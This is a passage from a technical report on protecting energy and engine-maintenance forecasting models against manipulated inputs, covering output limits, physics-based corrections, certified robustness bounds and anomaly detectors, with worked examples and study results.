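Few experiments measure output limits as a defence, and the clearest one concerns machine maintenance, not energy. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) uses simulated engine data to study forecasts of how many operating cycles an aircraft engine has left before it fails. An attacker who alters the sensor readings can make a healthy engine look worn out, which leads to unnecessary maintenance, or make a failing engine look healthy, which is far more dangerous.

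A fixed range did not stop either attack. If an engine has 10 cycles left and the attacker raises the forecast to 80, the forecast is still within the range because another engine could have 80 cycles left.

Arunkumar and colleagues therefore compared each forecast with the same engine's history. An engine's remaining life falls by one cycle per cycle, except while it is at the forecasts' upper cap, where it stays level. Suppose the last five accepted forecasts, oldest first, were 62, 60, 61, 58 and 58. Subtracting the cycles since each one gives 57, 56, 58, 56 and 57, with a median of 57. With a tolerance of 18 cycles, the monitor accepts a new forecast between 39 and 75. It sends any other forecast to a human planner instead of clipping it, and leaves it out of the history.

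The main measure is the attacker's reach, roughly the share of cases in which an attacker can flip the maintenance decision without setting off the monitor. The monitor cut this from 52.9% to 4.6% on healthy engines, and from 15.1% to zero for attacks that hide the failure on failing engines. It sent 2.7% of unmanipulated cases to a human. In the same study, an attacker who knew the defence defeated adversarial training in 48.5% of cases, although the researchers were testing their own method against alternatives.

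A patient attacker does much better by making small shifts that stay within the tolerance. The shifted forecasts enter the history of accepted forecasts and move the reference for the next comparison. When the monitor used a history of five forecasts, such an attacker kept 86.8% of the reach available with no monitor. Making the monitor more sensitive lowered this only to 77.5% and raised false escalations from 3.0% to 16.5% of unmanipulated cases. At an assumed $45 per escalation, false escalations then added $7.44 to the average cost of a decision, up from $1.33.

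Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that only a reference the attacker can't influence would solve this. Energy forecasters often have one. A load forecast can use the latest metered load, and a day-ahead price forecast can use the prices the exchange published the day before, if the operator gets these figures over a secure connection.

The engine test works so well because wear goes in only one direction. Load rises and falls every day within fairly regular bounds, so a rate limit still makes sense. Prices have no such bounds, and their real jumps can be very large.

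### Combining a network with physics

A forecaster can also let a physical model do most of the work. For wind power, the turbines' power curve converts predicted wind speeds into an expected output g. A neural network then adds a correction h for whatever the curve misses, limited to between −c and +c:

f = g + clip(h).

A perturbation can move the correction by at most 2c, so it can move the forecast by at most the change in g plus 2c. If the attacker can change wind speeds by 0.5 m/s, g should move by at most 10% of capacity, and with c at 5% the forecast should move by at most 20%. The same change added about twice as much to the error of the ordinary national model, but Heinrich and colleagues did not test this design.

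Limiting the network's correction to 5% of capacity also prevents it from fixing larger errors in the physical model, such as those caused by ice on the turbine blades.

Physics-informed neural networks use equations more loosely. Their training minimises

error on the data + λ × violation of the equations,

where λ sets how much the equations count. Nothing enforces the equations once training is over, so this method gives no guarantee like that of clipping.

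The best evidence for physics-informed neural networks as a defence comes from state estimation, which works out the voltages across a power grid from measurements taken at the same moment. Falas, Asprou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Power System State Estimation using Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, found that such a network was, in the best case, about 93% more accurate than an equivalent ordinary one when an attacker manipulated data at a critical point in the grid.

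A follow-up, *Learning Without Adversarial Training* (Falas, Asprou and colleagues, 2026), used a harder attack. The simulated attacker knows the grid and keeps the falsified measurements consistent with the laws of power flow, within normal tolerances, so a simple physics check would miss them. The researchers trained the network only on clean data and let it adjust the balance between data and equations during training. On a test grid with 118 nodes, its error was 55% lower than that of a network with a fixed balance.

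Both of those networks used the equations, so the 55% measures the benefit of a better balance, not of physics. Falas and colleagues caution that physics information does not automatically make a network robust. When they fixed the balance at the values training had eventually reached, the error was more than three times as high as with the adjustable balance.

These results don't carry over directly to forecasting. Voltages and power flows have to satisfy the equations at every moment, so each measurement constrains the others. Tomorrow's load depends partly on what millions of people decide to do, and no equation determines it in the same way.

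### Attacks that stay within the limits

An attacker who knows or guesses the limits can keep the forecast within them. Semi-targeted attacks are designed to do this. Heinrich and colleagues' version searches for the largest error within a chosen range by heavily penalising forecasts that fall outside it. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) models an attacker who increases the error step by step and stops just before the forecast's deviation would set off an alarm.

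The mirrored price forecast in the four-hour example is harder still to exclude, because any fixed range that allows the true prices also allows the same prices in a different order. A rate limit that treats rises and falls alike can't exclude it either, because the true prices rise by €20 an hour and the mirrored ones fall by the same amount.

Only a limit that depends on the hour could catch it, for instance one that expects low prices around noon on a sunny day.

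### The cost of cutting off real extremes

Narrow limits give stronger guarantees until the true value falls outside them. If y is above b, every clipped forecast is at or below b, and so

|clip(f) − y| ≥ y − b.

If forecasts are capped at 250 €/MWh and the true price is 600, the error is at least 350, even if the model predicted 600 before clipping.

German day-ahead prices have gone much higher than that. SMARD, the market data platform of Germany's network regulator, lists a price of €936.28 for 5 to 6 pm on 12 December 2024, when the country consumed 66.8 GWh and wind and solar supplied only 1.4 GWh. On 3 December 2026, during another period with little wind and sun, the price reached €994.19, according to *Dunkelflaute lässt Strompreis auf Höchstwert von 994,19 Euro pro Megawattstunde steigen* (Enkhardt, 2026). The price averaged €558.05 over the whole day. Even without an attack, a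 model with a limit of €250 would have had a mean absolute error of at least €308 that day.

Limits taken from past prices can fail quickly. The table applies four upper limits to the 2026 peak. The lower limit in the last three rows is −€135, the lowest price of 2024 in *Market Report 2025* by Amprion, one of Germany's grid operators. The €407 figure is the highest price of the last quarter of 2025, from SMARD's *records for solar and wind offshore*.

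| Range (€/MWh) | Basis for the upper limit | Guaranteed largest error if the price is inside | Smallest possible error at €994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −600 to 4,000 | Official market limit | 4,600 | 0 |
| −135 to 936 | Highest price of 2024 | 1,071 | 58 |
| −135 to 407 | Highest price of the last quarter of 2025 | 542 | 587 |
| −135 to 250 | Illustrative limit | 385 | 744 |

Part of the difference between the 2024 and 2026 peaks comes from the market's move to quarter-hourly prices in October 2025. The €994 price applied to a single quarter-hour, while dpa-AFX's *Dunkelflaute und teures Gas treiben Strompreise in die Höhe* (2026) reported an average of €937 for the full hour, almost exactly the old record. Shorter intervals have higher peaks, so a developer has to recalculate the limits when the intervals change.

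Extreme prices are rare but come in clusters. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, counted 35 hours above €300 in November and December 2024, or 2.4% of all hours, and 34 of them fell on five days. Capping forecasts at €300 would therefore do well in most tests but fail for hours at a time when prices spike.

Flexible plants can also save the most on those days. On 3 December 2026, electricity cost an average of €937 per MWh between 4 and 5 pm and about €310 between 10 pm and midnight. A forecast capped at €250 shows the same price for both periods, so it gives a scheduling program no basis for moving production to the late evening. Kortmann and Cramer's hydrogen plant uses 100 MW on average and can run 25% above that, so it could move 50 MWh into those two hours. Leaving that production in the expensive hour would cost about €31,000 more. By comparison, the inconspicuous mirror attack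 at ε = 0.1 cost the same plant €40,900 over a whole month.

A rate limit would have had the same problem. The fall from €937 to about €310 within roughly six hours averaged around €100 an hour.

### Are there natural limits for prices?

Cramer warned in 2023 that physical equations can restrict models of plants, but no comparable law restricts price forecasts, which have to extrapolate to new market conditions.

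Electricity prices in Europe's joint day-ahead auction have a hard legal limit, because the exchanges can't set a price outside an official range. *Harmonised maximum and minimum clearing prices for single day-ahead coupling* (2026), from ACER, the EU's energy regulation agency, puts the starting values at −€500 and +€4,000 per megawatt-hour. Clipping forecasts to the official range never cuts off a real price, so the error can never exceed the width of the range. But at the starting values that width is €4,500, which is too large to be useful to a factory when the average German price in 2024 was about €79.

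These limits can also change. If prices exceed 70% of the upper limit in at least two trading intervals, on at least two days within 30, the limit rises by €500 after a 28-day transition. The lower limit falls by €100 under an equivalent rule. Prices below −€350 in several countries triggered that rule in April 2026, and the lower limit has been −€600 since the auction of 28 May, according to NEMO Committee's *Harmonised Minimum Clearing Price for SDAC to Be Set to -600 EUR/MWh* (2026). A model with −€500 hard-coded would now use the wrong lower limit. The threshold for raising the upper limit is €2,800 (70% of the limit), nearly three times the December 2026 peak.

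The official limits have to be wide because markets sometimes malfunction. In June 2024, a technical failure separated the national markets, and the German price reached €2,325.83, as *Germany records highest hourly electricity price in history* reported. SMARD lists €936.28 as that year's highest price, so it evidently excludes the separated auction.

Merit-order models come closer to the kind of law Cramer had in mind. They rank power stations from lowest to highest running cost and add up their capacities until they cover the demand that wind and solar can't meet. The running cost of the last station needed sets the price. Suppose demand is 60 GW and wind and solar supply 20 GW. If 25 GW of plants run at €50, another 10 GW at €100 and 15 GW at €180, the price is €180.

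German power prices would rarely exceed an upper limit set by a cautious merit-order model. Tiedemann and Hirth (2025), in *Price spikes*, compared prices with such a benchmark and identified only 31 spikes in the roughly 87,700 hours from 2015 to 2024. However, all 31 were in 2023 and 2024, and they included the €936 peak. They attribute the pattern to genuine scarcity, because the price can rise far above any station's running cost when capacity runs short.

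The 2026 peak shows how far electricity prices can rise above fuel costs. Gas cost about €84 per MWh at the time, so even an inefficient power station that turns only 30% of its gas into electricity would have spent about €280 on fuel for each MWh it sold. The electricity price was more than three times that. A limit based on fuel costs would have prevented the model from forecasting the peak on the day when the forecast mattered most.

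A merit-order limit also depends on the load, wind and solar forecasts that an attacker may already have changed. In the example above, raising the wind forecast by 6 GW leaves 34 GW for the other power stations, and the calculated price falls from €180 to €100. If the operator used that price as a cap, it would lower a correct forecast of €180 to €100.

Cramer is therefore right that economics can't supply a hard limit on price forecasts that is also narrow enough to be useful. The argument goes too far if it means that economics can't restrict these forecasts at all. An operator could reasonably use a merit-order model to flag unusual prices for review, but an operator who lets the model overwrite the forecast will sometimes lose more money than an attacker would have taken.

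## Proving how far a forecast can move

An output limit of 0 to 60 MW still lets an attacker move a wind farm's forecast from 10 to 50 MW, because both values are within the limit. A certified bound guarantees that small changes to the inputs move the forecast only a little. For example, it might guarantee that if nobody has changed any wind speed by more than 0.5 m/s, a forecast of 30 MW is within 4 MW of the one the correct data would have given.

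The error under attack is then at most the clean error plus 4 MW. The guarantee limits only how far the forecast can move, not the clean error.

The operator sees only the inputs received, which may have been manipulated. But if the attacker moved each input by at most ε, the correct inputs lie within ε of the received ones. Bounds on the forecast for all inputs within ε of the received ones therefore also contain the forecast that the correct inputs would have produced.

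| Method | What it guarantees | How the cost grows |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | A range containing every forecast possible within the budget, often much too wide | In step with the cost of an ordinary forecast |
| Mixed-integer search | The exact highest and lowest forecast | Up to double for each extra unit that may be on or off |
| Randomised smoothing | A limit on how far the average forecast over many noisy inputs can move | In step with the number of noisy copies |
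| Lipschitz bound | A limit on movement for input changes of any size | Little for a crude bound, steeply for a tight one |

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation replaces each value passing through the network with a range that has a centre m and a radius r. A layer of weighted sums turns the centres into Wm + b and the radii into |W|r, where W holds the weights, b the constants, and |W| the weights without their minus signs. A ReLU unit, which computes max(0, a), raises either end of a range to zero if it is negative.

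For example, a network might have one input x and the output ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(0.8 − x). If the original input is 0.5 and an attacker can change it by at most ε = 0.1, x lies between 0.4 and 0.6.

1. 2x − 1 has centre 0 and radius 0.2, so it lies between −0.2 and 0.2. After the ReLU, the range is 0 to 0.2.
2. 0.8 − x has centre 0.3 and radius 0.1, so it lies between 0.2 and 0.4. The ReLU changes nothing.
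3. Adding the two ranges gives 0.2 to 0.6.

The true range is only 0.3 to 0.4. Up to x = 0.5 the output is 0.8 − x, which falls from 0.4 to 0.3. Above that it is x − 0.2, which rises back to 0.4.

The slack arises because each unit's range is computed separately, even though both units depend on the same x. An output of 0.6 would require x = 0.6, to make ReLU(2x − 1) equal 0.2, and also x = 0.4, to make ReLU(0.8 − x) equal 0.4. A linear model has no slack because its radius is exactly ε times the sum of the absolute weights. In a network, slack can build up from layer to layer.

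The CROWN method gives tighter bounds by using straight lines in x instead of plain ranges. Between 0.4 and 0.6, ReLU(2x − 1) never exceeds x − 0.4. Adding 0.8 − x cancels the x and gives an upper bound of 0.4, which is exact. For the lower bound, any line s(2x − 1) with s between 0 and 1 is valid. Setting s to 0 or 1 gives a lower bound of 0.2, while s = 0.5 gives the exact value, 0.3. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for the best slopes (*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, 2025).

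Plain intervals remain attractive because they take little computation. According to *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), interval operations require at most four times as much computation as ordinary ones. *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applied plain intervals and CROWN to models of physical systems and found that CROWN needed substantially more memory.

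### Why training on loose bounds can make a model too cautious

A developer can train a network on its bounds. If l and u are the lowest and highest forecasts that the bounds allow and y is the actual value, the loss for each record is

max( (l − y)², (u − y)² ).

This bound is never smaller than the true worst-case loss, so reducing it lowers the guaranteed maximum loss. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all recent state-of-the-art certified training methods have interval propagation at their core.

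If y is 0.3 in the small network, the true worst-case loss is 0.1² = 0.01, but the propagated range gives 0.3² = 0.09. Most of the penalty is for a movement that no attack can cause. Training can sometimes lower the penalty harmlessly by finding different weights for the same function. For x between 0 and 0.8, the network 0.3 + ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) gives the same forecasts as the small network, and its propagated range is 0.3 to 0.5. But training can also lower the penalty by making the forecast respond less to x, including to genuine changes.

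Suppose an attacker can change the temperature input by 0.25 in the earlier model of a town's load, and a loose bound makes the effect on the forecast look twice as large as it is.

| Training | Weight on temperature | Clean error | Error under the worst real perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 2.00 | 100 MW | 150 MW |
| Exact worst case | 1.65 | 106 MW | 146 MW |
| Bound twice as wide as the truth | 1.20 | 128 MW | 153 MW |

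The overcautious model is worse than the ordinary one even under attack, because its extra clean error outweighs its lower sensitivity.

### Exact search in small networks

Mixed-integer programming removes the looseness in the bounds by treating each ReLU unit as either on or off. When x is between 0.4 and 0.6, only ReLU(2x − 1) can switch, so the small network has two cases. The network is linear in each case, and its outputs range from 0.3 to 0.4 in both, so this range is exact.

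With k undecided units there can be 2^k cases, which is about a thousand for 10 units and more than four billion for 32. Solvers rule out most cases without examining them, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially. Interval propagation helps by showing which units can't switch, and it also gives safe values for the limits l and u that Xu and Teng's program needed for each unit. Even so, *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* reports that such programs scale too poorly to use during training or on realistic power system models.

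### A fuel-injection sensor with a guarantee

In *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications*, Wong, Schneider and colleagues (2020) tested certified training on a virtual sensor, a model that uses other measurements to estimate the amount of fuel injected into an engine. It estimates a present quantity, not a future one, but like many forecasting models it turns a series of readings into a number. The network has only one hidden layer of 32 ReLU units because it had to fit on an engine controller.

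Limits based on the noise in the real sensors allowed changes of up to 1% to each value in a series of readings from one sensor and up to 0.1% to a single reading from another. A ten-step PGD attack within these limits raised the standard model's mean relative error from 6.61% to 43.88%. Random noise of the same size raised it only to 8.76%.

For certified training, they used duality, an optimisation technique, to get a valid bound without an exact search. Afterwards, they computed the exact worst case for all 1,000 test records.

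| Training | Clean error | Error found by PGD | Exact worst case | Fast dual bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.61% | 43.88% | 45.63% | 50.09% |
| With random noise | 6.79% | 33.38% | 35.07% | 40.29% |
| Robust | 10.78% | 16.40% | 16.51% | 16.84% |
| Targeted robust | 6.53% | 34.26% | 35.55% | 38.78% |

Robust training cut the worst case by almost two thirds but raised the clean error by about four percentage points. It also made the fast bound nearly exact. PGD came close to the true worst case for every model, which suggests that attack tests are reliable on small networks. That may not hold for large ones, such as the national wind model, where the untargeted search missed worse perturbations.

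Accuracy matters most for large injections, between 60% and 100% of the maximum, so the targeted model's training loss gave a weight of 0.8 to the ordinary error on all records and 0.2 to the worst-case error on records in that range. Within the range, the guaranteed error fell from 17.78% for the standard model to 10.69%, while the clean error rose from 2.7% to about 3%.

Targeting removed most of the protection for small injections. For injections below 20% of the maximum, the targeted model's exact worst case was 107%, compared with 35% for the fully robust model. A grid operator could similarly protect load forecasts mainly for hours of high demand, when committing too few generators does the most harm.

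The guarantees in the table are averages over the test records, so a single estimate can be much further off. Each new input needs its own calculation. The exact search took about one second per record, or 15 to 20 minutes per model, which is fast enough for an hourly forecast but far too slow to run at every training step.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with any network, because it uses only the network's outputs. The operator makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on them and averages the forecasts. A small perturbation shifts the distribution of noisy inputs only slightly, so it still largely overlaps the original distribution and the average forecast can't change much.

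Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, extended this to models that forecast a probability distribution. They measure movement as the average gap between matching percentiles before and after the attack. For small perturbations, the movement per unit of perturbation is at most

(1/σ) × ∫ φ(Φ⁻¹(G(r))) dr.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, G(r) is the probability that the smoothed forecast is at most r, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The expression inside the integral never exceeds 0.4, so if an output limit keeps the forecast within a range of width B, the forecast can move by at most about 0.4 × B × (size of the perturbation) ÷ σ.

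The size of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the inputs. For a 60 MW wind farm and σ = 0.5, changing a single input by 0.1 can move the average forecast by at most 4.8 MW. If the model had 241 inputs and the attacker changed each by 0.1, the bound would be 74 MW, more than the farm's capacity. Smoothing gives a weak guarantee against an attacker who can alter every input, unless the noise is so strong that it also hides useful information.

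In tests on DeepAR, a recurrent forecasting network, smoothing significantly reduced the error under moderate and strong attacks in most cases, but sometimes slightly increased it under weak ones. Only the smoothed models have a certificate, but training on random noise did better than ordinary training at all attack strengths and tended to improve accuracy on unaltered inputs too. Noise training did better here than the earlier arithmetic suggests, perhaps because these attackers had a limit on the combined size of all their changes.

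The certificate applies to the average forecast over all possible noise. *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2022), which applies smoothing to several series at once, approximates this average with many samples. Using 100 noisy copies of the input takes about 100 times the computation of a single forecast and still leaves some sampling error.

### Bounds on the model's sensitivity

A Lipschitz constant L is a limit on how strongly a model can amplify any change in its inputs:

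|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ L × (size of δ).

Once L is known, a certificate takes only one run of the model, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) notes in a review of classifiers. Finding an L small enough to be useful is harder. A crude method is to multiply the layers' largest amplifications together. ReLU, tanh and sigmoid units never amplify a change, so only the weights matter (*WARP*, 2026). For the small network this gives √5 × √2, or about 3.16, so a change of 0.1 could move the output by up to 0.32. The network's steepest slope is actually 2, and between 0.4 and 0.6 it is 1.

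The crude bound multiplies the factors for every layer, so it becomes too large to be useful for deep networks. *Transformers and Their Roles as Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) derives such a factor for each layer of a model similar to Moirai, a large pretrained forecasting model. Even if the limits on the weights and on the values inside the network are both 1, the factor is 4, and twelve layers give a bound of almost 17 million. The bound for another forecasting model, *PA-RNet* (2025), applies to the module that corrects its text inputs, not to the forecast.

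Tighter bounds exist for small recurrent networks. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025) trained 100 networks to predict water levels in a simulated system of three tanks. They write each network out as one layer per time step and compute L for all the layers together with a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that solvers handle efficiently. The program grows with the number of hidden units and the length of the input series.

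For one time step, the certified bound L was less than 1% above the highest sensitivity that a gradient search could find. For long series, up to 100 steps, it was about 30% above that value. Testing ten million random pairs of inputs gave misleadingly low estimates of sensitivity, and the shortfall grew with the length of the series. Sensitivity was highest for short series because an error in the network's starting state had no time to fade. Operators who restart a recurrent model for every forecast should therefore include the starting state in the bound.

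### State space models

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* gives an exact formula for how far perturbed inputs can shift the forecast of a simplified model. A state space model keeps a short list of numbers, its state, and updates it at every time step. In the Spacetime design, an encoder processes the past values and a decoder produces the forecast, feeding its own predictions back in. If the encoder and decoder have one layer each and no nonlinear steps, the whole model reduces to a matrix H that turns past values into forecasts. For perturbations with a combined size of at most 1, the largest possible shift in the forecast is the largest singular value of H, which is the maximum factor by which H can stretch any input.

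The formula also shows that sensitivity comes from repeated products, within H, of the matrices that update the state. Suppose each hourly update multiplies part of the state by 1.05. After 84 hours, the length of the input window in the study's electricity test, a false value has grown 60-fold. With a factor of 0.95, it has shrunk to just over 1% of its original size. The error bound grows exponentially with the input window if the encoder has factors above 1, and with the forecast horizon if the decoder's feedback loop does.

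In tests on a noisy sine wave, the error under attack rose as the window and the horizon got longer. However, the encoders in the window test had factors below 1, so that test is not a clean check of the theory.

The formula doesn't cover the full Spacetime model, which has nonlinear steps. The study's defence for the full model is adversarial training, but the results don't clearly show a gain in robustness. On river flow data, adversarial training reduced the error under attack from 12.06 to 10.10, but it reduced the error without an attack more, from 10.62 to 7.35. The attack therefore added 2.75 to the error after adversarial training, compared with 1.44 before.

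Models that behave almost linearly are also easier to attack without access to them. On a series of daily US births, an attack based only on data raised the forecast error from 379 to 922.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate for one budget can't be scaled up to a larger one. In the small network, a change of 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.1. Scaling that bound to a change of 0.4 would give 0.4, but the output can move by 0.5 because x then reaches a region where the slope is 2. A Lipschitz bound covers changes of every size, but only because it uses the steepest slope everywhere.

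The budget can also be wrong. Wong and colleagues chose theirs to match sensor noise, but an attacker who controls a sensor may be able to change its readings by more than that. Other budgets are too large because they allow impossible inputs, such as solar output at midnight, and the bound then has to cover those too. Large models may have no usable certificate. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness doesn't yet imply security, describes interval and linear bounds as infeasible for complex architectures or high-dimensional data.

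None of these studies certifies the cost of a decision, but an operator can sometimes derive that guarantee from a limit on how far the forecast can move. In the four-hour example, the plant used more power in the €40 and €60 hours and less in the €80 and €100 hours. If a certificate guarantees that no hourly price forecast moves by €10 or more, the €60 hour will still be forecast as cheaper than the €80 hour, so the schedule stays the same.

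A weaker certificate still limits the loss. The plant moves production to another hour only if the forecast price for that hour is at least as low, so if each forecast is off by at most c, the move costs at most 2c per MWh. In the earlier attack, which changed two prices by €11 each, the limit was €22 for the 1 MWh moved, and the actual loss was €20.

This calculation assumes that the clean forecast was correct. If it was wrong, its error adds to the possible loss, and no certificate limits that error.

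## Detecting manipulated inputs before they reach the model

A certified bound holds only while the attacker stays within the budget, and the operator can't tell from the certificate whether that is the case. An input detector helps by comparing incoming data with historical patterns before the forecasting model uses the data, and raising an alarm when the two differ too much. An operator can put a detector in front of any model, including a large pretrained one that somebody else runs.

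### Building a detector

A developer builds a detector in four steps:

1. Choose features, which are numbers that summarise the incoming data.
2. Learn from past data which values of these features are normal.
3. Give new data a score for how far they are from normal.
4. Set a threshold above which the score triggers an alarm.

Suppose a grid operator receives a new temperature forecast for Zurich every six hours. A useful feature is the revision, meaning the new forecast for a given hour minus the previous forecast for the same hour. The simplest score is

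score = |revision − average revision| ÷ standard deviation of past revisions.

If past revisions follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1°C, a threshold of 2.6 flags about 1% of genuine revisions. If an attacker adds 2.2°C (the 4°F of the Swiss experiments) to an otherwise unchanged forecast, the revision scores 2.2 and is not flagged.

Using the difference between Zurich's and Basel's revisions as a feature would catch this attack. The two cities usually have similar weather, so this difference might have a standard deviation of only 0.5°C. Raising Zurich's temperature alone by 2.2°C would then give a score of 4.4. But an attacker who raises both cities' temperatures by the same amount would pass this check too.

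### One-class detectors

Operators have years of ordinary data but hardly any examples of attacks. One-class detectors suit this situation because they learn from ordinary data alone.

A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the region that contains most of the past data. Its score for a new set of features x is

s(x) = Σ αᵢ · exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) − ρ.

Each xᵢ is a set of features from the past, and its term in the sum grows as x gets closer to it. The developer chooses γ, which sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Training sets the weights αᵢ and the cutoff ρ. A negative score means x lies outside the boundary and triggers an alarm. Another setting, ν, caps the share of the training data outside the boundary, so ν = 0.1 allows up to 10%.

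The local outlier factor (LOF) compares how isolated a new point is with how isolated its neighbours are. The density around a point is 1 divided by its average distance to its k nearest neighbours, and

LOF(x) = average density around the neighbours of x ÷ density around x.

The full method also adjusts very small distances so that near-duplicates don't distort the result. A score near 1 is normal, and a much higher score is suspicious.

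This local comparison is useful for solar data because clear days closely resemble each other, while cloudy days vary a lot. If past clear days are typically 0.2 apart, a new clear day that is 0.6 from its nearest neighbours scores 3. If past cloudy days are typically 1.0 apart, a new cloudy day that is 1.2 from its nearest neighbours scores only 1.2, even though it is twice as far from its neighbours as the clear day.

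### A solar plant in Brazil

*Detecting and Mitigating Adversarial Examples in Regression Tasks* (Santana, Silva and colleagues, 2021) tested both detectors on data from a solar plant at the State University of Londrina. The plant has 1,020 panels, generates about 490 MWh a year and records its output every 15 minutes. The researchers trained two forecasting models, an LSTM and a temporal convolutional network (TCN), on data from December 2019 to June 2020 and tested them on July and August. A TCN slides filters along the past values without looking ahead.

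The researchers assume an attacker who has much of the training data but doesn't know the forecasting model. The attacker therefore computes FGSM perturbations on a simple substitute, a logistic regression, and adds them to some of the plant's readings. The researchers tried three patterns: readings chosen at random, every other reading, and alternating groups of attacked and untouched readings.

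The detector summarises each input window with 11 features. Seven are the minimum, mean, median, maximum, standard deviation and two ratios between them. The other four describe the shape of the series and include its entropy and its Hurst exponent, which measures how persistently the series moves in one direction. The Hurst exponent and the median were among the most informative features, while the two based on the minimum were of little use. When the detector flags a window, the system replaces it with the most recent window that passed.

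Santana and colleagues measured detection with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are real attacks) and recall (the share of attacks that cause an alarm):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

The average was close to 90%. The best single results were 95.9% for LOF and 93.1% for the support vector machine.

Without an attack, the forecasts had an RMSE of about 1.4 kW, roughly 2.5% of the plant's average output. The table shows how much this error increased under attack.

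| ε | LSTM, no detector | LSTM, support vector machine | LSTM, LOF | TCN, no detector | TCN, support vector machine | TCN, LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80% | 78% | 77% | 227% | 50% | 45% |
| 0.10 | 218% | 56% | 54% | 128% | 27% | 24% |
| 0.15 | 369% | 60% | 58% | 711% | 25% | 20% |
| 0.20 | 499% | 113% | 57% | 962% | 70% | 22% |

Detection removed most of the damage from larger perturbations but made almost no difference for the LSTM at ε = 0.05. The article's conclusion gives 77.6% as the largest remaining increase, but its results include the 113% in the table.

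The average F1 score covers budgets up to ε = 2, ten times the largest one in the forecasting test. Large perturbations are easier to detect, so the average probably overstates how well the detectors find the small ones that an attacker would prefer.

Ranking the detectors by F1 also put the wrong one first. The support vector machine had a significantly better F1 score than LOF, but LOF led to more accurate forecasts in all eight comparisons. LOF had better recall, and at these budgets a missed attack can do far more harm than an unnecessary replacement.

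Some error would remain even with perfect detection, because the replacement window is out of date. In the grouped pattern, the attacker alters only about three readings in a row, so the replacement is less than an hour old. But if an attack lasted from noon until 6 pm, the model would still forecast from noon data at sunset. Santana and colleagues suggest that the LSTM benefits less because it depends more on the order of the readings, which the replacements disrupt.

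They did not report how the detector changes forecasts when there is no attack, so the effect of false alarms is unknown. The attacks were also not designed to evade the detector. In *Dual-Objective Adversarial Attack on Wind Power Forecasting*, Liang, Liang and colleagues design attacks to be both harmful and hard to detect.

### Autoencoders and reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. If it has learned only from clean data, it should rebuild clean data well and manipulated data badly. The usual score is the squared difference between the input x and its reconstruction x̂:

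α = ‖x − x̂‖².

If an attacker adds a zigzag of ±0.1 to a window of 168 hourly loads and the autoencoder can't reproduce it, the score rises by about 168 × 0.1² = 1.68. A smooth increase of 0.1 that looks like slightly colder weather might add almost nothing, because the autoencoder has learned to reproduce cold days. The score therefore depends on how unusual a perturbation looks, which may have little to do with how much it harms the forecast.

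Cai, Li and Koutsoukos (2020) addressed this weakness in *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression* by including the model's output in the check. They tested the method on a simulated car that brakes automatically, not on energy data. A network estimates the distance to an obstacle from camera images, and an FGSM attack is designed to push that estimate to 100 m even when the obstacle is close. In one example, the error reached almost 20 m and the car crashed.

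Their variational autoencoder compresses each image into a probability distribution instead of fixed numbers, and also estimates the distance to the obstacle. Training ties the compressed version to the estimated distance. If an attack makes the network estimate 100 m, the autoencoder rebuilds an image with a distant obstacle, which looks nothing like the real image with a close one. The same idea could work for load forecasting. If false inputs produced a load forecast typical of a very hot day, the autoencoder would rebuild hot-day inputs, which would differ from the ones the operator received.

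### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

Cai and colleagues convert scores into p-values with a method called conformal prediction. The developer keeps some clean records, the calibration set, out of training and computes their scores. For a new input,

p = number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score ÷ number of calibration records.

The detector raises an alarm if p is below a chosen level, such as 1%. At that level, with 1,000 calibration records, it raises an alarm if fewer than 10 of them score at least as high as the new record.

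The level sets the false-alarm rate because a clean input from the same conditions is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. Ten of those places trigger an alarm, so the false-alarm rate is 10 ÷ 1,001, just under 1%. With only 50 calibration records, the lowest achievable rate is 1 in 51, or about 2%.

Conformal prediction controls only how often the detector flags clean data, so a detector with a poor autoencoder still has a 1% false alarm rate but misses more attacks.

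The guarantee also fails when conditions change. If the calibration records come from spring, an August heatwave may produce repeated false alarms. An operator can calibrate separately for each season or use recent data, but recent data may already include manipulated inputs.

Single p-values made the detector too sensitive, so Cai and colleagues draw N slightly different reconstructions of each input and combine their p-values:

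M = ∫ ∏ u · pᵢ^(u−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

M becomes very large when many of the p-values are small. Ten p-values of 0.01, for example, give an M of about 180 million, with a natural logarithm of 19. The detector then keeps a running total S and updates it at every step:

S = max(0, previous S + log M − δ).

It raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ. With δ = 12 and τ = 80, a log M of 19 adds 7 at each step, so the alarm comes after 12 steps.

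The detector raised no false alarms and missed no attacks in 100 normal and 100 attacked simulations for each of six settings. The average detection delay was between one and nine images, less than half a second. With no false alarms in 100 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% per run. The 1% guarantee also doesn't apply to this final detector, because the developer chooses τ and δ by experiment and the N reconstructions all come from the same input.

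Waiting for evidence to build up suits a camera that takes 20 images a second. With δ = 12 and τ = 80, detection took six images on average. For a price model that runs once a day, six steps would mean six days of manipulated forecasts.

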